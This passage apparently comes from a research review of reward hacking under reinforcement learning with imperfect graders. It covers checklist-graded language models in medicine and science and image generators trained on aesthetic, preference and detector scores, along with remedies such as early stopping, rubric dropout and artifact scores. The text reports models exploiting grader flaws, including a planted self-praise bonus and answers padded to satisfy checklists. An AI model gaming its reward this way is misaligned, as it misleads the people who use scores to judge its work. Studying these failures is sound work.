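| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak grader.

The share of false credits can rise without the model getting better at fooling the grader, if real improvements stop while false credits continue at the same pace. This probably explains part of the rise, because the judges' score for the medical model went from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then stopped improving. But the weak grader's score kept climbing, so false credit was also accumulating.

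Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell back to 0.277 by step 450. This decline is over-optimisation, although the final model still beat the original. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

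The two graders differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show what a single flaw does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted known flaws by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen surface feature, such as self-praise. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with the self-praise bonus the score fell to 36.1.

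The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because it hardly ever produced the rewarded feature by chance. A flaw in the grader therefore does harm only if the model's outputs trigger it during training.

### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that all three judges rejected, and used language models to sort them by cause. One of the criteria in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader could wrongly credit it in each of the three ways they found:

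- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0% of cases): the answer mentions the larger increase in plasma but not the dilution, and the grader accepts half of the requirement.
- *Treating the implicit as explicit* (34.6%): the answer says only that pregnancy dilutes the blood, and the grader fills in the comparison with red cells itself.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the answer says that blood changes during pregnancy, and the grader accepts it because the topic is right.

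The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking criteria rather than from one model's blind spots. Better graders would then make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

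### A signal for when to stop

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. Their *self-internalization gap* uses only the probabilities of the model in training:

1. Put the checklist in the prompt and have the model write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers with the checklist in the prompt.
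3. Calculate it again for the same answers without the checklist.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.9 with the checklist and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the checklist, even when it can't.

In all four runs, the gap followed the judges' score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak graders, the gap peaked partway through training, while the grader's own score gave no reason to stop. The practical benefit was modest. Across three model sizes in medicine, stopping at the peak of the grader's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of the judges' score on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the peak of the gap lost at most 0.13.

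In medicine, the judges gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the checklist. That was about twice the best score it reached without the checklist through training with the weak grader. Much of the required content was evidently in the model before training, but users don't supply checklists, so putting one in the prompt can't replace training.

A more serious limitation is that the gap tracks how well answers satisfy the checklist, so it doesn't reflect harm to qualities the checklist leaves out. With the strong graders, the gap kept improving until training ended, even though by then the judges preferred the original model when they compared answers without the checklist.

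### When the checklist is incomplete

For this comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 medical prompts and the model trained with the strong grader. When the three judges had the checklist, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
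|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, perhaps because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the checklists' weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Answers also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but its safety rating fell slightly.

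As answers met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed almost no relationship with those criteria. The judges' instructions tied the factual correctness rating to the number of errors, so a longer answer would score lower even if each claim were just as reliable. Judges were also instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but the 78.4% depends partly on it.

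Grading errors made the damage worse. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

Human judgments also provide some evidence that criteria about what to avoid are important. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports a test on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets that people had compared. A model using full checklists agreed with people's judgments 79.3% of the time, but only 72.8% without the negative criteria.

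Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly by changing the reward. They combined the checklist score with *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, so an answer needed both to score well. Using the same base model and medical training collection, they raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0% while keeping checklist coverage similar. GPT-5.4 judged the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. The judge was less independent this time because the new reward covered correctness and padding, which those instructions emphasise.

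*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important advice by meeting several easy criteria. Standard checklist training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the advice suited the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

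Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it, raised the second score from 26.0 to 34.9. Answers that were 42% shorter reached only 27.1. Adding up credit for individual criteria therefore accounts for part of the harm, but about two-thirds of the loss remained after grouping. Grouping also creates compound requirements, which weak graders often credit when an answer meets only part of them.

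### How well the evaluators agree with people

Nearly all the evaluators in these experiments are language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their evaluators' grades with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria; a perfect score is 100. The three judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, similar to agreement between human graders on comparable tests. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

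But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the judges. So when it credited a criterion that all three judges rejected, the judges may sometimes have been wrong. This makes the 15–28% shares for the strong grader harder to interpret than the much larger shares for the weak one. The experts had also marked answers by older GPT-4 models, not by a model trained to score well with a grader.

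This check covers only grading against a checklist. No people compared the trained and original models' answers without a checklist, so people have not directly confirmed the 78.4% preference for the original.

The checklist's quality may matter more than the grader's. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that Gemini picked the better of two answers 83.0% of the time with human-written checklists, but only 54.0% with model-written ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Language models also wrote the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training.

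### Hiding some criteria at each step

*Rubric Dropout* notes that a fixed checklist rewards the same shortcut at every step. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted list, for example, will satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt. At each training step, Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of each checklist's criteria from the reward. They used the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so GRPO could still compare them.

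On average, this doesn't change the direction of training, but it makes some rewards noisier than others. Suppose two answers each beat a third by 3 points, one by meeting a single criterion with weight 3 and the other by meeting three criteria with weight 1. If training drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both answers lead by 1.5 points on average. The variance of the lead is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25 for the first answer, but only 0.5 × 0.5 × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 0.75 for the second. The answer that relies on one criterion therefore gets a less dependable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

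The training grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the held-out judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test questions and checklists were not in the training data. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Held-out judge's assessment | Medicine, full checklist | Medicine, 50% hidden | Science, full checklist | Science, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
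| Average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria wrongly credited by the grader, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its best with dropout, compared with 21.5 with the full checklist. Stopping at the peak without dropout would work better than continuing to train with it. In medicine, adding dropout to early stopping would help little, and hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none.

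The evidence for the medical improvement is also weak. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 with half the criteria hidden and 23.2 with all of them visible. In a second run with half hidden, it scored 23.1, so the gain disappeared. This was the only medical setting in which Yang and colleagues repeated ordinary dropout. The science results are more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

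Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because hiding one leaves the other to reward the same shortcut. Hiding similar criteria together improved late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. Neither version corrects the grader's mistakes on the remaining criteria or adds criteria that were never written.

### Sub-scores that fall while the total rises

Training a model on its total checklist score can worsen a quality that the checklist includes. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As they trained Qwen3-4B on the total score, it kept rising, but the style score stalled and the conciseness score within that group fell steadily. Style had few criteria and little weight, so the model could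 gain more by adding content than it lost by becoming wordy.

Their remedy standardises the scores for each group of criteria separately across the answers to the same prompt, as GRPO normally does with the total, and then averages the groups with equal weight. Suppose a checklist has 8 points for facts and 2 for style. Answer A gets 4 for facts and 2 for style, and answer B gets 7 and 0. B has the higher total, 7 to 6. After standardisation, A scores −1 for facts and +1 for style, B scores the reverse, and the two answers tie.

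The table gives average test scores over steps 400–600, with the better of two dropout rates for each test.

| Test | Ordinary total | Rubric Dropout | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

Balancing had little advantage over dropout in medicine, where the weights were already the most even. When Xia and colleagues averaged the groups' raw scores without standardising them, the chat result fell to 64.8, below the result for the ordinary total, probably because the groups with the widest spread of scores dominated the average.

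Balancing reduced the loss of conciseness but didn't stop it. Average answer length on the chat test grew from 3,279 at step 400 to 4,496 at step 600, compared with 5,180 under the ordinary total. The method relies on the same grader's marks, so it doesn't correct false credits, and it can't balance a quality for which the checklist has no criteria.

To capture qualities the checklists missed, Xia and colleagues added the part of a preference-trained reward model's score that the checklist groups could not predict. This raised the chat result to 79.6, but the reward model alone reached 77.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward model, which can bring back the biases that checklists were meant to avoid. The team tested it only on chat because they lacked suitable reward models for science and medicine.

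Another approach is to repair the checklist before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. This answer earns full marks on a checklist that covers only the name of the capital. In the paper's method, one language model searches for bad answers that earn full marks, and another revises the checklist to catch them. Grading with the revised checklists identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. The method can fix only the gaps the first model finds, and a generator may discover others during training.

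## Images trained on beauty, preference and object-detection scores

People who ask an image generator for a picture usually want it to match their description, look good and look real. Each score that developers use to train these generators measures only part of this.

### How a score changes an image generator

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues treated each step in which an image generator removes noise as one decision in a series. A program scores only the finished picture, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. The score can be any number, and one they used was the size of the compressed image file.

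*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used scoring programs that are themselves neural networks, which lets developers calculate which small changes to the generator would raise the score. Training this way raised a beauty score more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues' method did. On prompts naming common animals, the pictures first improved and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images.

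Much of the newer work uses GRPO or a related method.

### What the scores measure

Four kinds of score are common:

- An *aesthetic predictor* estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks. According to Black and colleagues, the widely used LAION predictor learned from 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10, and the highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. It doesn't take the prompt into account.
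- A *human-preference model*, such as HPS, PickScore or ImageReward, is a reward model for pictures that also takes the prompt into account.
- An *object detector*, such as Grounding DINO, looks for the objects that the prompt names.
- A *prompt-matching model*, such as ORM, judges whether the picture as a whole fits the prompt.

For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a pair of scissors", a picture with a recognisable bird above recognisable scissors can get full marks from the detector even if the scissors have three handles.

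### Training on one score at a time

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's open model Janus-Pro on HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM separately, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. They tracked all three scores throughout, along with several others that no run optimised.

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and prompt-matching scores. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and their objects were less accurate. The scores for this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Clark, Vicol and colleagues had found a milder version of the same problem in 2023, when training on HPS made pictures more colourful but less photorealistic.

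Training on the detector or ORM had the opposite effect. The generator produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and beauty and human-preference scores fell. A plain background makes objects easier to detect, and *Reward Score Matching* (2026) also notes that a detector-based score favours simple, unambiguous images.

All four runs produced pictures with deformed or merged objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

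### Why damaged pictures kept their high scores

Hong and colleagues tested whether the scores penalise such damage by collecting 202 pairs of pictures, each with one undamaged picture and one with visible faults. The table shows each score's accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it ranked the undamaged picture higher, counting a tie as half.

| Score | Undamaged higher | Tie | Damaged higher | Accuracy |
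|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

HPS did no better than random guessing, which would land at least this far from an even split about a third of the time. The aesthetic predictor's result is harder to explain by chance and suggests that it slightly favours damaged pictures. This may be because elaborate pictures look more attractive but also have more parts that can go wrong.

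Grounding DINO and ORM failed differently, giving both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, the undamaged picture usually scored higher. A tie does not discourage the damage during training, just as a word counter does not discourage false summaries.

In one pair of pictures for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the damaged one scored higher on both HPS (0.290 against 0.227) and ORM (1.0 against 0.60). The detector gave both 0.9.

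### Adding a score for damage

Hong and colleagues then built a score for the missing quality. They asked a small vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, whether an image contained unrealistic faults. The score was the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program repeatedly reworded the question based on the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images.

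This artifact score ranked the undamaged picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%. That figure is too high if some of those pictures were also used to tune the question.

They added the artifact score to each reward and tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce a picture of mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture's consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the overall score. The small Janus-Pro has 1 billion parameters and the large one has 7 billion.

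| Training reward | Small model, overall | Large model, consistency | Large model, realism | Large model, aesthetics | Large model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.278 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPS + artifact | 0.380 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| Detector + artifact | 0.382 | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.494 |
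| ORM | 0.370 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |
| ORM + artifact | 0.396 | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| HPS + detector | 0.379 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| HPS + detector + artifact | 0.401 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

Every trained version of the small model beat the original, even on realism. The original was weak, so training on a flawed score could still improve it. The large model was better to begin with, and training it on HPS alone made its pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, so its overall score fell below that of the original large model.

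Hong and colleagues conclude that combining HPS with the detector only partly solves the problem, since the pictures still looked saturated and distorted. On this benchmark, though, the combination improved all three of the large model's ratings and beat either score paired with the artifact score. The artifact score raised realism and the overall result in every comparison, but it lowered aesthetics whenever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

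These ratings come from GPT-4o. If it also overlooks some malformed hands and rackets, the benchmark understates the damage.

### Combining preference with a checklist

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which people compared the results. The team trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters. Most of the team works at Arena, which runs public leaderboards, and their preference model was trained on about 5 million votes from Arena's image leaderboard.

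They combined it with two checklists for each prompt. The faithfulness checklist covers whether the picture contains everything requested, and the constraint checklist covers whether it contains anything the user wouldn't want. The constraint checklist counts only for strict prompts, such as one for a spaceship with "no background", because an open prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for additions.

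Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained generator's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts.

| Reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference + faithfulness | 58.9% |
| Preference + faithfulness + constraints on all prompts | 60.5% |
| Preference + faithfulness + constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% |

Training on preference alone produced almost no overall gain, because the generator increasingly left out requested content. Adding the faithfulness checklist corrected this but encouraged the generator to add things the prompt had ruled out. For example, when a prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse, which is easier for a checklist grader to recognise. The constraint checklist was meant to discourage such additions.

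Training on more scores doesn't necessarily help. An older recipe combined PickScore, HPS and a text-matching score, and at some stages added detector or text-rendering scores, but it won only 29.0% of comparisons.

Ban and colleagues also examined 205 failures of the best generator in the table. The recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each fault and used it to cancel above-average preference scores. For example, if a picture's score is 1.2 standard deviations above average and a detector finds garbled text, the score drops to zero. A below-average score doesn't change, and a picture without the fault gets no bonus.

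With the vetoes, the win rate was 63.5%, about the same as before. When Ban and colleagues instead rewarded pictures for passing the detectors, the win rate fell to 52.6%. They argue that such a reward creates another target for training to exploit. But they also gave this reward the same weight as preference, so a lighter weight might have reduced the win rate less.

The final model averages the trained changes from the versions with and without vetoes, and it won 66.0% of comparisons. In blind votes on Arena's leaderboard, it gained 69 points over the original FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version without vetoes gained 57 points, and the difference is within the margin of error. People therefore confirmed that combining preference with checklists helps, but it remains unconfirmed whether the vetoes add anything. The preference model was trained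 on votes from the same leaderboard, so other users' tastes may differ.

### A separate limit for each prompt

A preference model may give even the best picture of a grey wall a lower score than an ordinary picture of a sunset. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores varied widely between prompts. They argue that pushing scores for every prompt toward one common target causes over-optimisation where the target is out of reach, since pictures can then get closer to it only by exploiting faults in the score.

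In the paper's formula for the usual method, training minimises a constant minus the weighted scores. This objective always favours a higher score, however good the picture already is. Changing the constant wouldn't fix this, because every update would stay the same.

They replace the common target with limits for each prompt:

1. The original generator makes 50 pictures for the prompt, and several reward models score them.
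2. A program keeps the pictures that no other picture beats, meaning that none is at least as good on every score and better on one. If three pictures score (0.9, 0.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4), it keeps the first two.
3. Training moves the scores of new pictures toward those of the pictures it kept, matching the two groups so that the total distance is as small as possible.

GPT-4o also checks for early signs of damage so that the reward model responsible can be dropped from training. This removed HPS, which had matched people's choices in 72.9% of test pairs, and a text-matching score based on CLIP, which had matched them in 60.3%. The two remaining reward models, ICT and HP, had matched them in about 88%. Training then continued on these two, with targets drawn from the generator's latest pictures so that the limits could rise.

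The full method improved 17.1% of pictures on all four scores at once, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum with a common target. A weighted sum with limits for each prompt reached 13.7%, so most of the gain must have come from other parts of the method, such as the matching or the removal of weak reward models.

Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They chose the full method's pictures over the original generator's 76.3% of the time, and over those from a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four scores 79.6% of the time. The full method's narrowest win was 61.3%, against a generator trained on HP alone. HP, an accurate reward model, was evidently a better target alone than when mixed with weaker ones.

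### Loss of variety

All of these scores measure one picture at a time. If a user asks for four pictures of a dog and gets the same high-scoring dog four times, the repetition doesn't lower any score. Even a perfect measure of each picture's quality would have this problem.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* why training favours repetition. Suppose the original generator is equally likely to produce two pictures whose scores differ by 0.1. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.1, the best strategy makes the higher-scoring picture 2.7 times as likely as the other. At a weight of 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring picture.

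In practice, the penalty protects variety less well than this suggests, because training calculates it only on pictures that the generator still makes. Once a kind of picture stops appearing, nothing pushes the generator to make it again.

Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open generator, on PickScore and measured how much its pictures for the same prompt differed from one another. This measure fell from 0.647 to 0.376 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.401 with a KL penalty, so the penalty prevented less than a tenth of the loss. Some of the lost variety may have come from bad pictures, whose loss would not matter.

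### Penalising only suspicious pictures

A stronger KL penalty would keep more variety, but He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that it slows learning because it applies to every picture. If the original generator usually draws the wrong number of objects, the penalty also discourages pictures with the right number. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how a strong fixed penalty slows improvement while a weak one risks collapse.

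A counting test supports this argument. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 41% with a penalty weight of 0.04, and to 77% with no penalty.

A method called GARDO penalises only the pictures whose training scores look undeserved. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch with lower training scores, then subtracts the average of the same share for the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A picture that scores higher than 95% of the batch on the training score, but only 30% on average on the other two, gets 0.65. The penalty applies to roughly the top 10% of pictures by this measure. GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator at least every 100 steps.

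To protect variety, GARDO multiplies each above-average picture's advantage in training by its distance from the most similar picture in its group. If two above-average pictures have the same advantage but distances of 0.1 and 0.5, the more unusual one counts five times as much. GARDO doesn't adjust below-average pictures this way, so they gain nothing from being unusual.

The table shows the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, which uses a detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. Training did not use PickScore or HPSv3, a newer version of HPS.

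| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety adjustment | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3, but the uniform penalty did better on both held-out scores. He and colleagues also report good results on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, but GARDO used those two scores to choose which pictures to penalise, so these results are weaker evidence.

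The uniform penalty's advantage could reflect less progress on GenEval. A second experiment, with a different training algorithm called DiffusionNFT, allows a closer comparison. After 400 steps, the uniform penalty had reached 0.72 on GenEval and 11.51 on HPSv3. By step 1,200, GenEval had risen to 0.90 but HPSv3 had fallen to 10.04. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 in 400 steps. Even with GARDO, variety fell by a third in this experiment, from the original's 21.84 to 14.57.

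In Liu, Li and colleagues' PickScore experiment, GARDO kept variety at 0.444, compared with 0.401 for the ordinary KL penalty and 0.469 for their own method, DRIFT. DRIFT adds random noise to the prompt's numerical representation during training and rewards pictures for differing from others in their group. It caps that reward because noisy, low-quality pictures can also differ greatly from the rest.

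DRIFT's training used the same measure of difference, so a separate measure is more informative. It shows how much of the original generator's range survived, with the original set at 1. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.07, GARDO 0.14 and DRIFT 0.17.

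## Turning up prompt guidance in image generation

Most image generators have a *guidance scale*, a number that sets how strongly each picture is pulled toward its prompt. Unlike fine-tuning on image scores, changing the guidance scale doesn't alter the generator's weights, the internal numbers it learned in training, so researchers can compare the same generator under weak and strong optimisation pressure.

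### How guidance works

Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture, typically over dozens of steps. The early steps set the layout and main colours, and later ones add detail. The models learn to do this by predicting the noise that developers have added to real pictures.

In 2022, Ho and Salimans introduced *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the method most generators use. During training, developers remove the prompt from some examples, often 10–20%, so the model also learns to predict noise without one. At each step of generation, it makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference:

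guided noise = noise without prompt + w × (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

In this convention, w = 0 ignores the prompt, w = 1 uses the ordinary prompted prediction, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans assigned 0 to the ordinary prompted prediction, so their 0.3 is 1.3 here.

Suppose a pixel must end up between −1 and 1. Its current value is 2.0, which is the clean value plus 2 times the noise. The model predicts noise of 0.90 without the prompt and 0.75 with it, which gives clean values of 0.2 and 0.5. The next step halves the noise level from 2 to 1.

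| | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided noise | 0.90 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.15 |
| Implied clean value | 2.0 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.80 | 2.0 − 2 × 0.15 = 1.70 |
| Value after the step | 0.80 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.40 | 1.70 + 1 × 0.15 = 1.85 |

At w = 5 the pixel is heading for a value that no finished picture can have.

The proxy here is how clearly a picture suggests its prompt. Ho and Salimans' derivation implies that guidance at scale w roughly multiplies a picture's probability by p(prompt | picture)^(w − 1). Suppose that, without guidance, a generator is equally likely to draw two pictures for "malamute", but p(prompt | picture) is twice as high for one of them. At w = 4, that picture becomes 2³ = 8 times as likely as the other.

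### The trade-off in 2022

Ho and Salimans tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with two scores based on an image-recognition network called Inception. The *Inception Score* is high when the network can confidently tell what each picture shows. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. With only one number per picture, the formula would be:

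FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID is better. If both sets average 5 on a single feature, but the real pictures have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones 1, the FID is 1. A loss of variety therefore worsens FID even if every picture looks real.

| w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unguided) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
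| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3.0 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both the Inception Score and FID. Beyond a guidance strength of 1.3, the Inception Score kept rising while FID got worse, and by 2.0 FID was worse than with no guidance. Pictures became clearer but less varied, and strong guidance saturated their colours.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports a similar trade-off with written prompts in Google's Imagen. Saharia, Chan and colleagues used *CLIP score* to measure how well pictures matched their prompts. The CLIP network turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between a picture's list and its prompt's. More guidance improved the match but made pictures look unnatural. The best FID came from a w of only 1.35 in the model that generates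 the initial small picture.

### Measurements on later generators

*Guidance Matters* (2026) reports a finer sweep on Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator from 2023. Higher is better in both columns.

| w | Prompt match | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.564 | 0.440 |
| 7.0 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| 8.0 | 0.594 | 0.417 |
| 10.0 | 0.594 | 0.404 |

Prompt match stopped improving at a guidance level of about 8, but variety kept falling as guidance increased. Stronger guidance still helped somewhat with prompts that require reasoning, which are scored separately. That score rose from 0.205 to 0.223 between levels 8 and 10.

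The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 seems to gain less from extra guidance. On 200 prompts, its CLIP score rose from 30.39 at w = 4.5 to 30.62 at 5.4, then fell to 30.27 at 9.3. The human-preference score HPS v2 rose throughout, from 29.23 to 29.50. These differences are small, and the results don't include margins of error.

HPS v2 is a poor guide to realism at high w. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", it scored Stable Diffusion XL's picture 31.45 at w = 5.5 and 32.60 at w = 20, although the stronger guidance had visibly damaged the picture. Part of the reason is that HPS v2 tends to favour saturated colours. When researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, HPS v2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did another preference score, ImageReward.

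This bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. To show this, the researchers built a method called TDG and tuned it to beat ordinary guidance on HPS v2. On 3,200 prompts, it won 67% of comparisons with ordinary guidance at w = 5.5. They then calculated that TDG moved the predictions in the direction of the prompt as far as ordinary guidance would at a w of about 8.3. TDG won only 47% of comparisons with ordinary guidance at that strength.

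### Why colours become over-saturated

Saharia and colleagues trace the saturation to predicted values outside the range of real pictures, like the 1.70 in the example above. The model has to continue from a picture unlike any in its training data. Cutting such values back to 1 leaves large areas of the picture at the maximum.

Saharia and colleagues' remedy, *dynamic thresholding*, finds a high percentile of the pixel values at each step, ignoring their signs. If that percentile is 1.7, the program limits all values to between −1.7 and 1.7, then divides them by 1.7, so a pixel at 1.7 becomes 1 and one at 0.85 becomes 0.5. They found that this made strongly guided pictures much more realistic. But the method requires a fixed pixel range, and many later generators work on a compressed version of the picture that has no such range.

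*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) splits the change that guidance makes into two parts. The parallel part multiplies the whole predicted picture by one number, and the orthogonal part changes the picture's content.

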